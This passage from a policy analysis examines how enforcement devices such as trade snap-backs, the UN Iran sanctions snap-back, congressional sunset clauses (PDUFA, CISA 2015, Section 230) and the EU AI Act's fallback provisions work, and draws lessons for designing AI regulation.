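The penalty could also be much larger than the harm. In an ordinary dispute, the winner could withdraw only benefits "of equivalent effect", and the loser could choose to pay money instead. Neither limit applied to disputes over cars. If a Korean rule cost American carmakers $20 million a year, the ordinary penalty would be worth about $20 million, but a 2.5 per cent tariff on $10 billion of Korean cars would cost $250 million.

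Grimmett (2011), in *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)*, gives the car tariffs that could return as 2.5 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in Korea. Korea's tariff was higher, but Korea had more to lose because it exported far more cars to the United States than it imported from there. The United States could not bring back its 25 per cent tariff on trucks, even in a dispute about trucks, which kept the penalty at a level both governments could accept.

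The tariff had to come down once the offending country corrected its breach. If the two countries disagreed about whether it had, the panel would reconvene and decide within 90 days. The whole procedure would end after ten years if no panel had found a breach in that time, which gave each country a reason to comply.

Neither country appears to have used the snap-back, in which case it expired in March 2022. We can't tell from this whether it worked. The threat may have discouraged breaches or helped to settle complaints early. But Grimmett notes that countries rarely took disputes to panels under American trade agreements anyway, and a 2.5 per cent tariff may have been too small to have much influence.

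Limiting the penalty in a trade agreement gives a country little protection if its partner can impose a larger one under another law. In 2025 the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on Korean cars under a national security law, without convening a panel or finding that Korea had broken the agreement. It cut the rate to 15 per cent from 1 November as part of a wider deal, according to S&P Global. Even the lower rate was six times what the snap-back would have allowed.

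### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so once the Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China could have stopped it from imposing them again.

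Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously that month, got round this by changing what the Council would vote on. Just Security, a legal website, and the research organisation Crisis Group both describe the procedure:

1. A state that takes part in the JCPOA notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Within ten days, the Council's president puts forward a resolution to continue the relief, if no other member has done so.
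3. If the Council has not adopted that resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

A veto of continued relief would therefore bring the sanctions back. If fourteen members voted to continue the relief and Britain voted against, the sanctions would return. Deadlock normally protects a country that has an ally among the permanent members, but under this design it favoured sanctions.

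Under the JCPOA, a single member state could bring back sanctions if it believed Iran had broken the deal. The deal had a procedure for discussing complaints first, but no panel ruled on whether Iran had broken it. This made the threat faster and more certain than the Korean one, and also much easier to dispute.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that the power itself would expire on 18 October 2025, and that any new UN sanctions after that would face the ordinary veto.

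### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it also tried to restore UN sanctions, partly because a UN ban on arms sales to Iran was about to expire. Resolution 2231 named the United States as a JCPOA participant, and the American government argued that this gave it a "fixed right" to start the snap-back procedure. Its legal case, circulated by the United Nations (2020), was that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change the text of a binding resolution.

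Every other party to the JCPOA, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected the claim. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American move, and the Council's president declined to take it further. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force. Almost no other government acted on the announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

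The American reading had some basis in the text, since the resolution listed the United States by name and contained no rule for what happened if a participant left. But governments have to carry out sanctions, by freezing bank accounts and searching ships. If most of them think the party that triggered an automatic penalty had no right to do so, the penalty has very little effect.

### The return of sanctions in 2025

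Iran began to exceed the JCPOA's nuclear limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. In January 2020, Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure. At the time, The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a guide to the Council's work, reported that they meant to save the deal and described a snap-back as a distant possibility.

On 28 August 2025 the three governments notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. They argued that it was enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. The power was due to expire in October, so they could not wait much longer. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back into its nuclear sites and accounted for its enriched uranium, but they did not think Iran had done enough.

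South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the resolution to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September the resolution won four votes, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025)). Nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. It needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto.

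China and Russia then proposed extending both the JCPOA and Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, as Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes. The extension would have preserved the threat of renewed sanctions while talks continued. The proposal failed on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the following evening, New York time. They included arms and missile embargoes, asset freezes and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. The sanctions returned automatically because the Council had not adopted a resolution to prevent it. The Council did not determine that Iran was in breach, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) said it had.

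Iran said that the snapback had no legal basis, and Russia and China agreed. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. In their view, the sanctions never returned and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The European governments had a better claim than the United States had in 2020, since they were still in the JCPOA and most of the Council supported them. The dispute still matters in practice because the sanctions are weaker if Russia and China, which both voted for the toughest of them in 2010, now refuse to apply them.

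### What happened to the inspections

The JCPOA had given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, unusually wide access to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran cut much of that access in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to weapons grade, but the agency could no longer check where it was.

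On 9 September, during the 30-day countdown, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The threat of sanctions probably helped produce the agreement. Iran warned that the agreement would lapse if the sanctions returned, and after they did, its foreign minister said it no longer applied. Iran formally ended it in November 2025, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium and the bombed sites. By then, inspectors had visited some undamaged facilities, but not the bombed enrichment sites.

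The bombing had done more to stop inspections than anything the Security Council did, so the snap-back does not explain all of this. Iran might also have used the Cairo agreement to delay until the Europeans' power to trigger the snap-back expired, and then restricted access anyway. But the sequence fits the warning Iran had written into the JCPOA ten years earlier, that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

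### When the threat works, and when using it ends the deal

The power to take away a benefit secures compliance only while the benefit is worth more than the cost of complying. Iran broadly kept to the nuclear limits until 2019. The snap-back was available throughout that period and when Iran began to break the limits. The main change was that American sanctions had taken away most of what Iran gained from the deal. Suppose that sanctions relief was worth 100 a year to Iran and that keeping to the limits cost it 40. Iran would lose 60 by breaking the deal. If American sanctions cut the value of the relief to 30, Iran would be 10 better off breaking the deal, even if a breach was certain to bring the UN sanctions back.

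Once a party uses a snap-back, it can no longer threaten to use it. Resolution 2231 made this worse by bringing back all the earlier sanctions together, so the European governments could not restore a few and hold the others in reserve. It also included no procedure for lifting them again, so the Council would have to pass a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran therefore had little reason to believe that giving inspectors access after September 2025 would bring relief. The Korean agreement handled this better, because the tariff had to come off when the breach ended and a panel could enforce that.

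The October deadline also did damage. Putting an expiry date on a relief programme can encourage talks, but when the power to punish is due to expire, its holder has to use it before the deadline or lose it. The European governments might have preferred to keep threatening sanctions through the winter, but they could do so only if the Council agreed to an extension on terms that both they and Russia would accept.

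A law that eased some duties for a frontier developer in exchange for outside testing could avoid several of these problems. After a breach, the regulator could escalate gradually, as bank regulators can, and the law could state what the developer must do to have each duty lifted again. Above all, evaluators' access should be a separate duty that continues after the penalty returns, not part of what the developer gives in exchange for relief. Otherwise, a developer that loses the relief also loses its reason to let evaluators in, just when the regulator most needs to know what the company is doing. A state can impose this duty on a company within its borders more easily than the Security Council could impose it on Iran, though a company that can move its work abroad has some of Iran's freedom to leave.

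## Laws that expire unless Congress renews them

Sunset clauses can make legislators more willing to compromise, as Dziuda and Loeper argue, but they also let opponents end a law by blocking its renewal. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on who would suffer if the law lapsed.

### The case for temporary laws

Most laws that Congress passes contain an expiry date somewhere, according to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007). Many US states use sunset clauses to force regular reviews of agencies and licensing boards, a practice the Mercatus Center describes as almost unknown in the federal government.

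Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default. The difference matters in Congress because passing laws there is so hard that the default often decides the outcome.

The U.S. Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make Congress debate the need for an army regularly and in public. In the First Congress, some members thought that a law taxing imports needed no expiry date, since a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Congress sided with Gerry and gave the law an expiry date.

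Gersen thinks that laws about newly recognised risks should normally be temporary, mainly because legislators know least about a new danger when they first vote on it. An expiry date prompts them to reconsider the law when they know more, and it limits the damage from a law they passed in a panic.

Suppose a safety rule costs 10 a year and would prevent 30 a year of harm if a new danger is real. Legislators think there is a one-half chance that the danger is real, and they will know the answer after two years. A permanent rule that nobody can repeal is worth 200 over ten years if the danger is real and −100 if it isn't, which averages 50. A rule that expires after two years, and that Congress renews only if the danger is real, is worth 200 if it is real and −20 if it isn't, which averages 90.

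This advantage disappears if Congress often fails to renew a good rule. When opponents block renewal even though the danger is real, the rule produces only two years of benefit, worth 40. If they succeed half the time, the average value of the temporary rule falls to 50, the same as the permanent rule's. Gersen's argument is strongest where legislators can act on what they have learned, but lobbying may prevent that.

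### Hidden costs and repeated lobbying

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) argues for the opposite presumption, that laws should normally have no expiry date. Its main examples are tax cuts. In 2010 the staff of Congress's joint tax committee listed 251 tax provisions that would expire between 2009 and 2020, while their lists from the early 1990s each had fewer than twenty.

Congress usually counts the cost of a tax law over a fixed period, often ten years. Over ten years, a tax cut of $50 billion a year counts as $500 billion if it is permanent, but $100 billion if it expires after two years. The smaller figure is misleading if everybody expects Congress to renew the tax cut. Kysar cites a similar argument by Manoj Viswanathan, who wrote in 2007 that Congress uses sunset clauses to pass lasting laws disguised as temporary ones.

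Defenders of expiry dates reasonably reply that Congress counts the cost of a permanent tax cut only once, leaving out everything after the tenth year, but must count the cost of a temporary one at every renewal. Kysar answers that this works only if Congress follows its own budget rules, which it can change or ignore. The tax law of July 2025 supports her point, since its extensions of expiring tax cuts had no cost in one official estimate.

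Kysar's other main objection is that expiring laws encourage lobbying. A company whose tax break expires every two years has to win support for it five times in a decade. Each time, legislators who control the renewal can expect campaign donations or other help. Kysar also doubts that legislators can tell in advance which laws should expire, or when. Pressure from interest groups may stop them from using what they have learned by the renewal date. Companies also find it harder to plan under a law that may soon end.

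Kysar accepts that her objections are weaker for emergencies and experiments than for provisions that expire to meet a budget target. This narrows her disagreement with Gersen. Most AI safety rules would be closer to experiments than to tax cuts, and their direct cost to the Treasury is small, so Congress would have little reason to use an expiry date to hide it. The objection about lobbying still applies, because frontier developers can afford to lobby at every renewal and the people a safety rule protects mostly cannot.

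### Does an expiry date help a bill to pass?

Legislators often add an expiry date to win over hesitant colleagues. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tried to measure how well this worked in the 110th Congress (January 2007 to January 2009).

Comparing bills with and without sunset clauses would not show whether the clauses help bills pass. Sponsors may add a clause because a bill is already in trouble, which would hide any benefit. Experienced sponsors, whose bills may be more likely to pass anyway, may also use the clauses more often, which would make them look more effective than they are.

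To get round this, Fagan and Bilgel looked for an "instrument", something that affects whether a bill has an expiry date but has no other connection with whether the bill passes. They chose the number of children that the legislator had. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 bills from childless legislators, 10 have an expiry date and 4 of the 100 become law, while for legislators with four children the numbers are 15 and 5. If family size affects a bill's success only through the expiry date, then the five extra dates produced one extra law, so each date would have raised a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

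Fagan and Bilgel actually estimated the choice to include an expiry date and the bill's chance of passing together, to allow for unmeasured factors affecting both. They found that a sunset raised the chance of passage by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent among bills that had one. Both figures probably mean percentage points, because models of this kind normally report a difference between two probabilities.

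The 60 per cent figure is hard to believe if it does. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in a Congress become law, and most of the others die because no committee takes them up. An expiry date would not help a bill that nobody intends to consider. The lower figure is a better guide because it describes bills whose sponsors thought a date was worth including. The average for all bills relies on extrapolating to bills that had no sunset.

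Family size may also be a flawed instrument. Older legislators may have more children and more seniority, which helps them pass bills. Family size varies with religion and perhaps with party, and the majority party's bills pass more often. Parents may also sponsor different kinds of bills. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences but can't be sure they have caught them all. Although there are thousands of bills, Congress has only 535 voting members, which limits the number of independent comparisons by family size.

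The study therefore gives modest support to the idea that sunsets help bills pass, but very little guidance on how much they help. Underhill and Ayres (2022) likewise suggest that sunset clauses affect whether legislators reach the compromises needed to pass a law. They use examples from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Congress set one provision to expire on 30 September 2020 and let another last as long as the national emergency. The choice between a fixed date and a condition matters for bargaining because a condition such as "during the emergency" gives power to whoever can declare the emergency over.

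### Drug companies and the fees that fund their regulator

For more than thirty years, Congress has renewed the FDA's temporary power to charge drug companies fees. Before 1992, the agency had a long backlog of applications for new drugs, and companies could not predict when it would decide. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let it charge fees in exchange for meeting performance goals, as American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* explains. The power lasts five years at a time, and the current term ends in September 2027. After that, the agency will need a new law to keep collecting the fees, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*.

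Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do in return for the fees. Congress receives the letter with the agency's recommendations and then has to pass the law. Minutes from the FDA (2026) list ten officials at one meeting in March, along with seven people from the industry's two main trade associations and companies such as Pfizer, Amgen and Bayer. Other FDA minutes record the two sides revising the letter phrase by phrase.

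The latest letter, for 2028 to 2032, took 127 negotiating sessions (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). The FDA published it in August 2026 for comment until 16 October. According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, Congress must receive the final version by 15 January 2027, more than eight months before the fees expire.

The agency gets steady funding for drug reviews, and companies get target dates for decisions and more chances to correct problems before a rejection. The new letter keeps the existing targets for reviewing applications, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*. It adds a meeting with the FDA three to six months before a company applies, to discuss the company's factory, and another after the FDA inspects the site. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the letter would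 also allow a one-time extension of a target date.

The drug industry defeated an early proposal to charge a company $10 million for running a drug's first human trial overseas. By April 2026, negotiators had replaced the charge with a $2 million discount for running that trial in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The approaching expiry date did not make the companies accept a penalty, probably because the FDA also needed a deal.

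FDA review times have fallen a great deal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review an application in 1992, and that the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby arguing for renewal, and its comparison of an average with a median may exaggerate the improvement, because a few very slow reviews can raise an average a lot. Even so, the choice of statistic alone is unlikely to explain a fall from more than two years to about one.

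This is better evidence for the fees than for the expiry date. Extra money and clear targets could have shortened reviews under a permanent law too. The five-year limit gives both sides a regular chance to change the targets and a known date by which they must finish negotiating.

Critics can also accuse the FDA of "capture", meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, because of this arrangement. The agency depends partly on the companies' money and negotiates its performance goals with them. Consumer groups attend separate meetings. At the sixth, in April 2026, the FDA (2026) gave them an overview of an agreement it had already drafted with the companies. The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and access to data for independent researchers.

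If the fees lapsed, the FDA would lose money and companies would wait longer for decisions, so both have good reason to agree. A lapse would also hurt patients, but their representatives cannot hold up the deal to get something in return. The subject of the talks may also favour companies, because it is much easier to set a target for speed than for good judgement.

The arrangement has some protections against capture. The goals set timelines for the FDA's decisions without requiring it to approve any drug, the law does not let the fees replace money from Congress, and Congress can change the deal when it votes. The central question in the capture debate is whether faster reviews let through more unsafe or ineffective drugs, and figures on review times don't measure that.

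Because Congress can refuse to renew a law, renewal also attracts unrelated demands, as the USMCA review did. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) observed that recent renewals had all taken unexpected turns, and predicted that the White House or Congress would use the next one as a bargaining chip. An unrelated dispute can therefore derail terms that a regulator and an industry have carefully negotiated.

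### A legal shield for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed in 2025. The Act encourages companies to share signs of cyberattacks with the government and each other. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that reports an attack might reveal its own mistakes, and rivals that exchange information might break antitrust law. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims. It also restricts public access to the information and how regulators may use it, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025).

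These protections were set to expire after ten years. Both parties supported them as the expiry date approached, and a House committee voted unanimously to renew them until 2035. But Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, refused to allow a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wanted an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Act has since depended on short extensions in spending laws.

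| Date | What happened | Protection then lasted until |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act lapsed | – |
| November 2025 | The law that ended a government shutdown revived it | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act lapsed again | – |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law revived it | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extended it | 11 December 2026 |

The first lapse lasted about six weeks and the second four days. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February 2026 law applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that had kept sharing information during the lapses therefore regained their protection.

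In November 2026 a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to renew the Act until 2035, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The groups hoped to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the standoff had not ended. In early December the Act was days from its next expiry date.

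At the time of the first lapse, officials and experts feared that the government was receiving less information, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The best evidence on what happened next comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share such information. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one well-placed person's impression, not a count of reports before and after the lapse, and the alliance's members are companies that had already decided to share.

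Daniel had also noticed fewer alerts from the government's cybersecurity agency, but he attributed this to staff and budget cuts. Anyone measuring the effect of the lapses would have to separate it from the effect of those cuts.

Existing arrangements might well survive a short lapse. *After the sunset* finds that temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour after they end. It argues that some compliance never depended on enforcement, and that organisations may keep habits they formed under the law. A bank that has already written its sharing agreements and trained its staff loses little by carrying on for six weeks, especially if it expects Congress to restore the protection retroactively. But a company that has not yet begun has to persuade its lawyers to start a programme under a law that may end within months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*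 (2026) likewise describes the difficulty of planning under these conditions.

The expiry date gave Paul more power in the Senate. If the Act had been permanent, he would have needed a majority to attach the speech amendment. Because the Act had to pass again, he could refuse to bring it forward as chairman of the committee responsible. He still did not get the amendment, because congressional leaders kept putting short extensions into spending bills. The Act survived but nobody could rely on it, which few of those involved wanted.

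It also produced no concessions from the companies. They had the most direct interest in renewal, but Paul's condition concerned the conduct of federal officials, so no promise by a bank or an electricity company could meet it. Daniel wanted a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to update the Act for AI, for instance to cover "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Gersen hopes renewal dates will produce improvements of this kind, but here the dispute over speech displaced them.

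The stalemate may end in 2027. Democrats will control Congress from January, so Paul should lose the committee chair. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat and the main sponsor of a ten-year renewal, is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior, also supports one.

### Threatening to end Section 230

The cybersecurity law already had an expiry date. Some legislators have tried to add one to Section 230, a permanent law from 1996 that prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material they consider objectionable.

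In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, published a draft bill to end Section 230's legal protection for technology companies on 31 December 2025. They hoped that Congress and the companies would use the 18 months to agree on a replacement. According to the committee's *Energy and Commerce Leaders Unveil Bipartisan Draft Legislation to Sunset Section 230*, the companies could either work with Congress or lose the protection entirely.

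The sponsors' explanation for why Section 230 reform had stalled was close to bargaining theory, since large technology companies kept their protection if talks failed. Nearly 25 bills to amend the law had appeared in the previous two Congresses, and McMorris Rodgers accused the companies of lobbying to kill them. "Our goal is not for Section 230 to disappear," she told a hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Witnesses Mixed on Proposed Section 230 Repeal*. Pallone (2024) said in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr* that a sunset would give Congress time to discuss which parts were worth keeping.

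The industry opposed the plan. In *New Bill Would Sunset Section 230* (2024), the technology trade group Chamber of Progress accused the sponsors of "holding Section 230 hostage" with no replacement ready, and compared the plan to national debt limit deadlines. In a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, opponents credited Section 230 with helping the internet grow. Congress did not pass the bill.

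Legislators tried again in December 2025. Harriet Hageman, a House Republican, introduced a bill intended to force Congress to reform Section 230, according to her office's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025). In the Senate, five Republicans and five Democrats, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, proposed to repeal Section 230 two years after their bill became law.

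*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025) quotes supporters of the bill who had different aims. Richard Blumenthal told the companies to "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever". Graham welcomed support for repeal itself, so that people harmed by the platforms could sue. If enough legislators want repeal, companies have less reason to negotiate, because their concessions may not save the immunity.

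The sponsors also want different things from the platforms. Durbin accuses them of failing to protect children from exploitation, while Marsha Blackburn, another sponsor, accuses them of silencing conservatives. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, opposes a sunset because he thinks platforms would remove more posts to avoid lawsuits, as Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) reports. A company cannot easily satisfy all three with one reform.

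The basic weakness was that the expiry date existed only in a bill. Suppose Section 230 is worth $10 billion to a platform, and accepting reforms would cost it $2 billion but preserve the rest. If a sunset is already law and the platform sees an even chance that Congress will extend the protection anyway, refusing to negotiate has an expected cost of $5 billion, so it should accept the reforms. If the sunset is only a bill with a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the chance of a later extension is still even, the expected cost falls to $0.5 billion, and the platform will do better by lobbying against the bill.

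The companies have behaved as this example predicts. Before a Senate hearing in March 2026, NetChoice, a trade group, was still defending Section 230 as a "critical legal firewall". The Commerce Committee had not taken up the bill by then, and the bill was still pending there later in the year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Hawley New Mexico Attorney General demand action to protect children online*. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

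A narrower change is more likely to pass. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Senate leaders have included a bill by Durbin and Josh Hawley in a package of amendments to the defence bill. The Durbin-Hawley bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly helped the abuse happen. Because it changes the law directly, its supporters don't need to bargain with the companies.

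Courts may also be doing more than the sunset bills to change the companies' position. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Beadon, calls this a "huge deal" because the law's main value was to end weak cases early, before a platform had spent much on lawyers. In a separate case, Medill reported, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for endangering children. If such losses continue, Section 230 will be worth less to the platforms, but they may want a clear new law more than they did in 2024.

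Section 230 may give Congress no such leverage over AI developers. At the March hearing, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a chatbot's answers are not somebody else's content, because the company designs and trains the model. If courts agree, AI developers have no Section 230 protection to lose. Congress would first have to grant them protection, and could then set its conditions and expiry date.

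### Who has to win the next vote

An expiry date puts pressure on whoever needs the law to continue. If a law benefits companies, they need Congress to renew it, and legislators can ask for something in return. This is partly why drug companies accept a negotiation every five years. AI developers would be in a similar position if the pre-emption of state AI laws had a time limit, such as the three years in one current proposal.

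If a temporary law restricts companies, its supporters have to win a vote to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Supporters introduced bills to make the ban permanent, but Congress did not pass them, and the ban ended in 2004 without opponents having to repeal it. Opponents of a temporary duty to test AI models could use the same strategy, and they would need to control only one chamber, or perhaps one committee, when the duty was due to expire.

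By contrast, Congress renewed most of the expiring powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, after a short extension and an intense debate. Those powers belonged to the government, so it had good reason to argue for keeping them. The two laws fit the idea that a temporary law is more likely to be renewed when a powerful group would lose something if it lapsed. But two laws are too few to prove a pattern, and public opinion about guns and terrorism differed in many other ways.

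Even a law that benefits companies gives legislators leverage only if the companies can provide what the legislators want. The FDA's negotiators can ask drug companies for fees or factory meetings, but banks and power companies could not give Rand Paul the rule he wanted about federal officials and free speech. A single committee chair may gain more from an expiry date than the legislature as a whole does, and may use it for a purpose unrelated to the law.

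Frequent extensions also give companies less reason to make concessions before the deadline, because they can expect another extension with retroactive protection. Letting a law lapse for longer would make the threat of expiration more believable, but it could also interrupt the activity the law was meant to encourage. In the cybersecurity case, that would mean fewer warnings about attacks.

An AI law could reduce this problem by letting developers' protections expire while keeping their duties in place. For example, Congress might protect developers from some lawsuits over the safety incidents they report, but only for five years unless it renewed the protection. The duty to report would not expire, for the same reason that evaluators' access should outlast a snap-back. Developers would have a reason to support renewal, and legislators could use the occasion to update the reporting rules.

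Congress may sometimes be willing to pass a law only if the duty it imposes has an expiry date. What applies after the duty expires then matters more than the date. For example, developers might want Congress to renew a federal testing rule if stricter state laws would otherwise replace it, but they would have much less reason to want this if nothing would.

The length of the term is a harder choice. A five-year term is long for AI, and a testing rule could become obsolete well before it ends. Annual renewal would keep the rule current, but would give lobbyists more opportunities to influence it and make it harder for developers to plan. If an agency could update the technical details between votes, Congress would not need a short term to keep the rule current. A fast-growing industry may also have far more money and influence when a law comes up for renewal than when Congress first passed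 it.

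## The EU AI Act's fallbacks for missing codes and standards

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and set dates from which companies must obey it. Lawmakers expected codes and technical standards to fill in the details before those dates, and wrote fallback provisions in case they did not arrive. Two of these let the European Commission, the EU's executive, write the missing rules itself. It has used neither, although most of the standards are more than a year late.

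### What applies if the guidance is missing

The Act puts different duties on two groups of companies. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Article 53). If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Article 55). The second group makes "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and those in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

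The safest way for a company to show that it complies is to follow a "harmonised standard", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators then presume that the company meets the duties the standard covers.

| What is missing | Article | Fallback | Does the Commission have to decide to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard for general-purpose models | 53(4), 55(2) | Developers may rely on an adequate code of practice, or show compliance by other adequate means | No |
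| An adequate code by 2 August 2025 | 56(9) | The Commission may issue common rules | Yes |
| A standard the Commission has requested | 41 | The Commission may adopt common specifications | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. There must also be no published standard, and no prospect of one "within a reasonable period". A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard, while a company that uses its own method must justify that it is at least as good. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution".

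These powers are much weaker than a hammer provision, because they have no effect unless the Commission acts. The duties still start on their fixed dates, and each company has to work out alone how to meet them. Missing guidance therefore burdens companies but has few consequences for the Commission and the standards bodies.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models. Without a request, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications either, so the code of practice may remain the main guide for frontier developers for years.

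### A code that was late for one deadline and early for another

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the process. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and a third, on safety and security, applies to the most capable ones.

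Article 56(9) required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025 (SpringLex). *Europe's New AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the EU published it on 10 July. That was 69 days late, but 23 days before the Commission could have started writing common rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly finished its waste rules just before the landfill bans were due to take effect.

The drafters missed the May deadline, which is not surprising because it carried no consequence. It's harder to say why they finished before August, because the developers' duties began on the same day as the Commission's power to issue common rules. The drafters may have cared only about the duties. Technology companies and other businesses had also asked for a postponement, which the Commission refused, according to Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice*. The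 refusal probably helped, because developers would have needed the code much less if their duties had started a year later.

### Who signed, and what a signature was worth

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies that had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Euronews, 2025). A later list, on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 names, including Anthropic. Some small firms have dropped off, such as Accexible, which was listed in April 2026. All the large signatories named in 2025 remain listed.

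Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach", in a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. No Chinese developer signed, according to TechInformed.

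The European Commission offered signatories of the code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would trust them more than companies that proved compliance in other ways. In its *General FAQ*, it acknowledged that signatories might need time to put every measure in place, including those for cybersecurity. In its guidelines, it warned other developers to expect more requests for information and access to their models. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a developer's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

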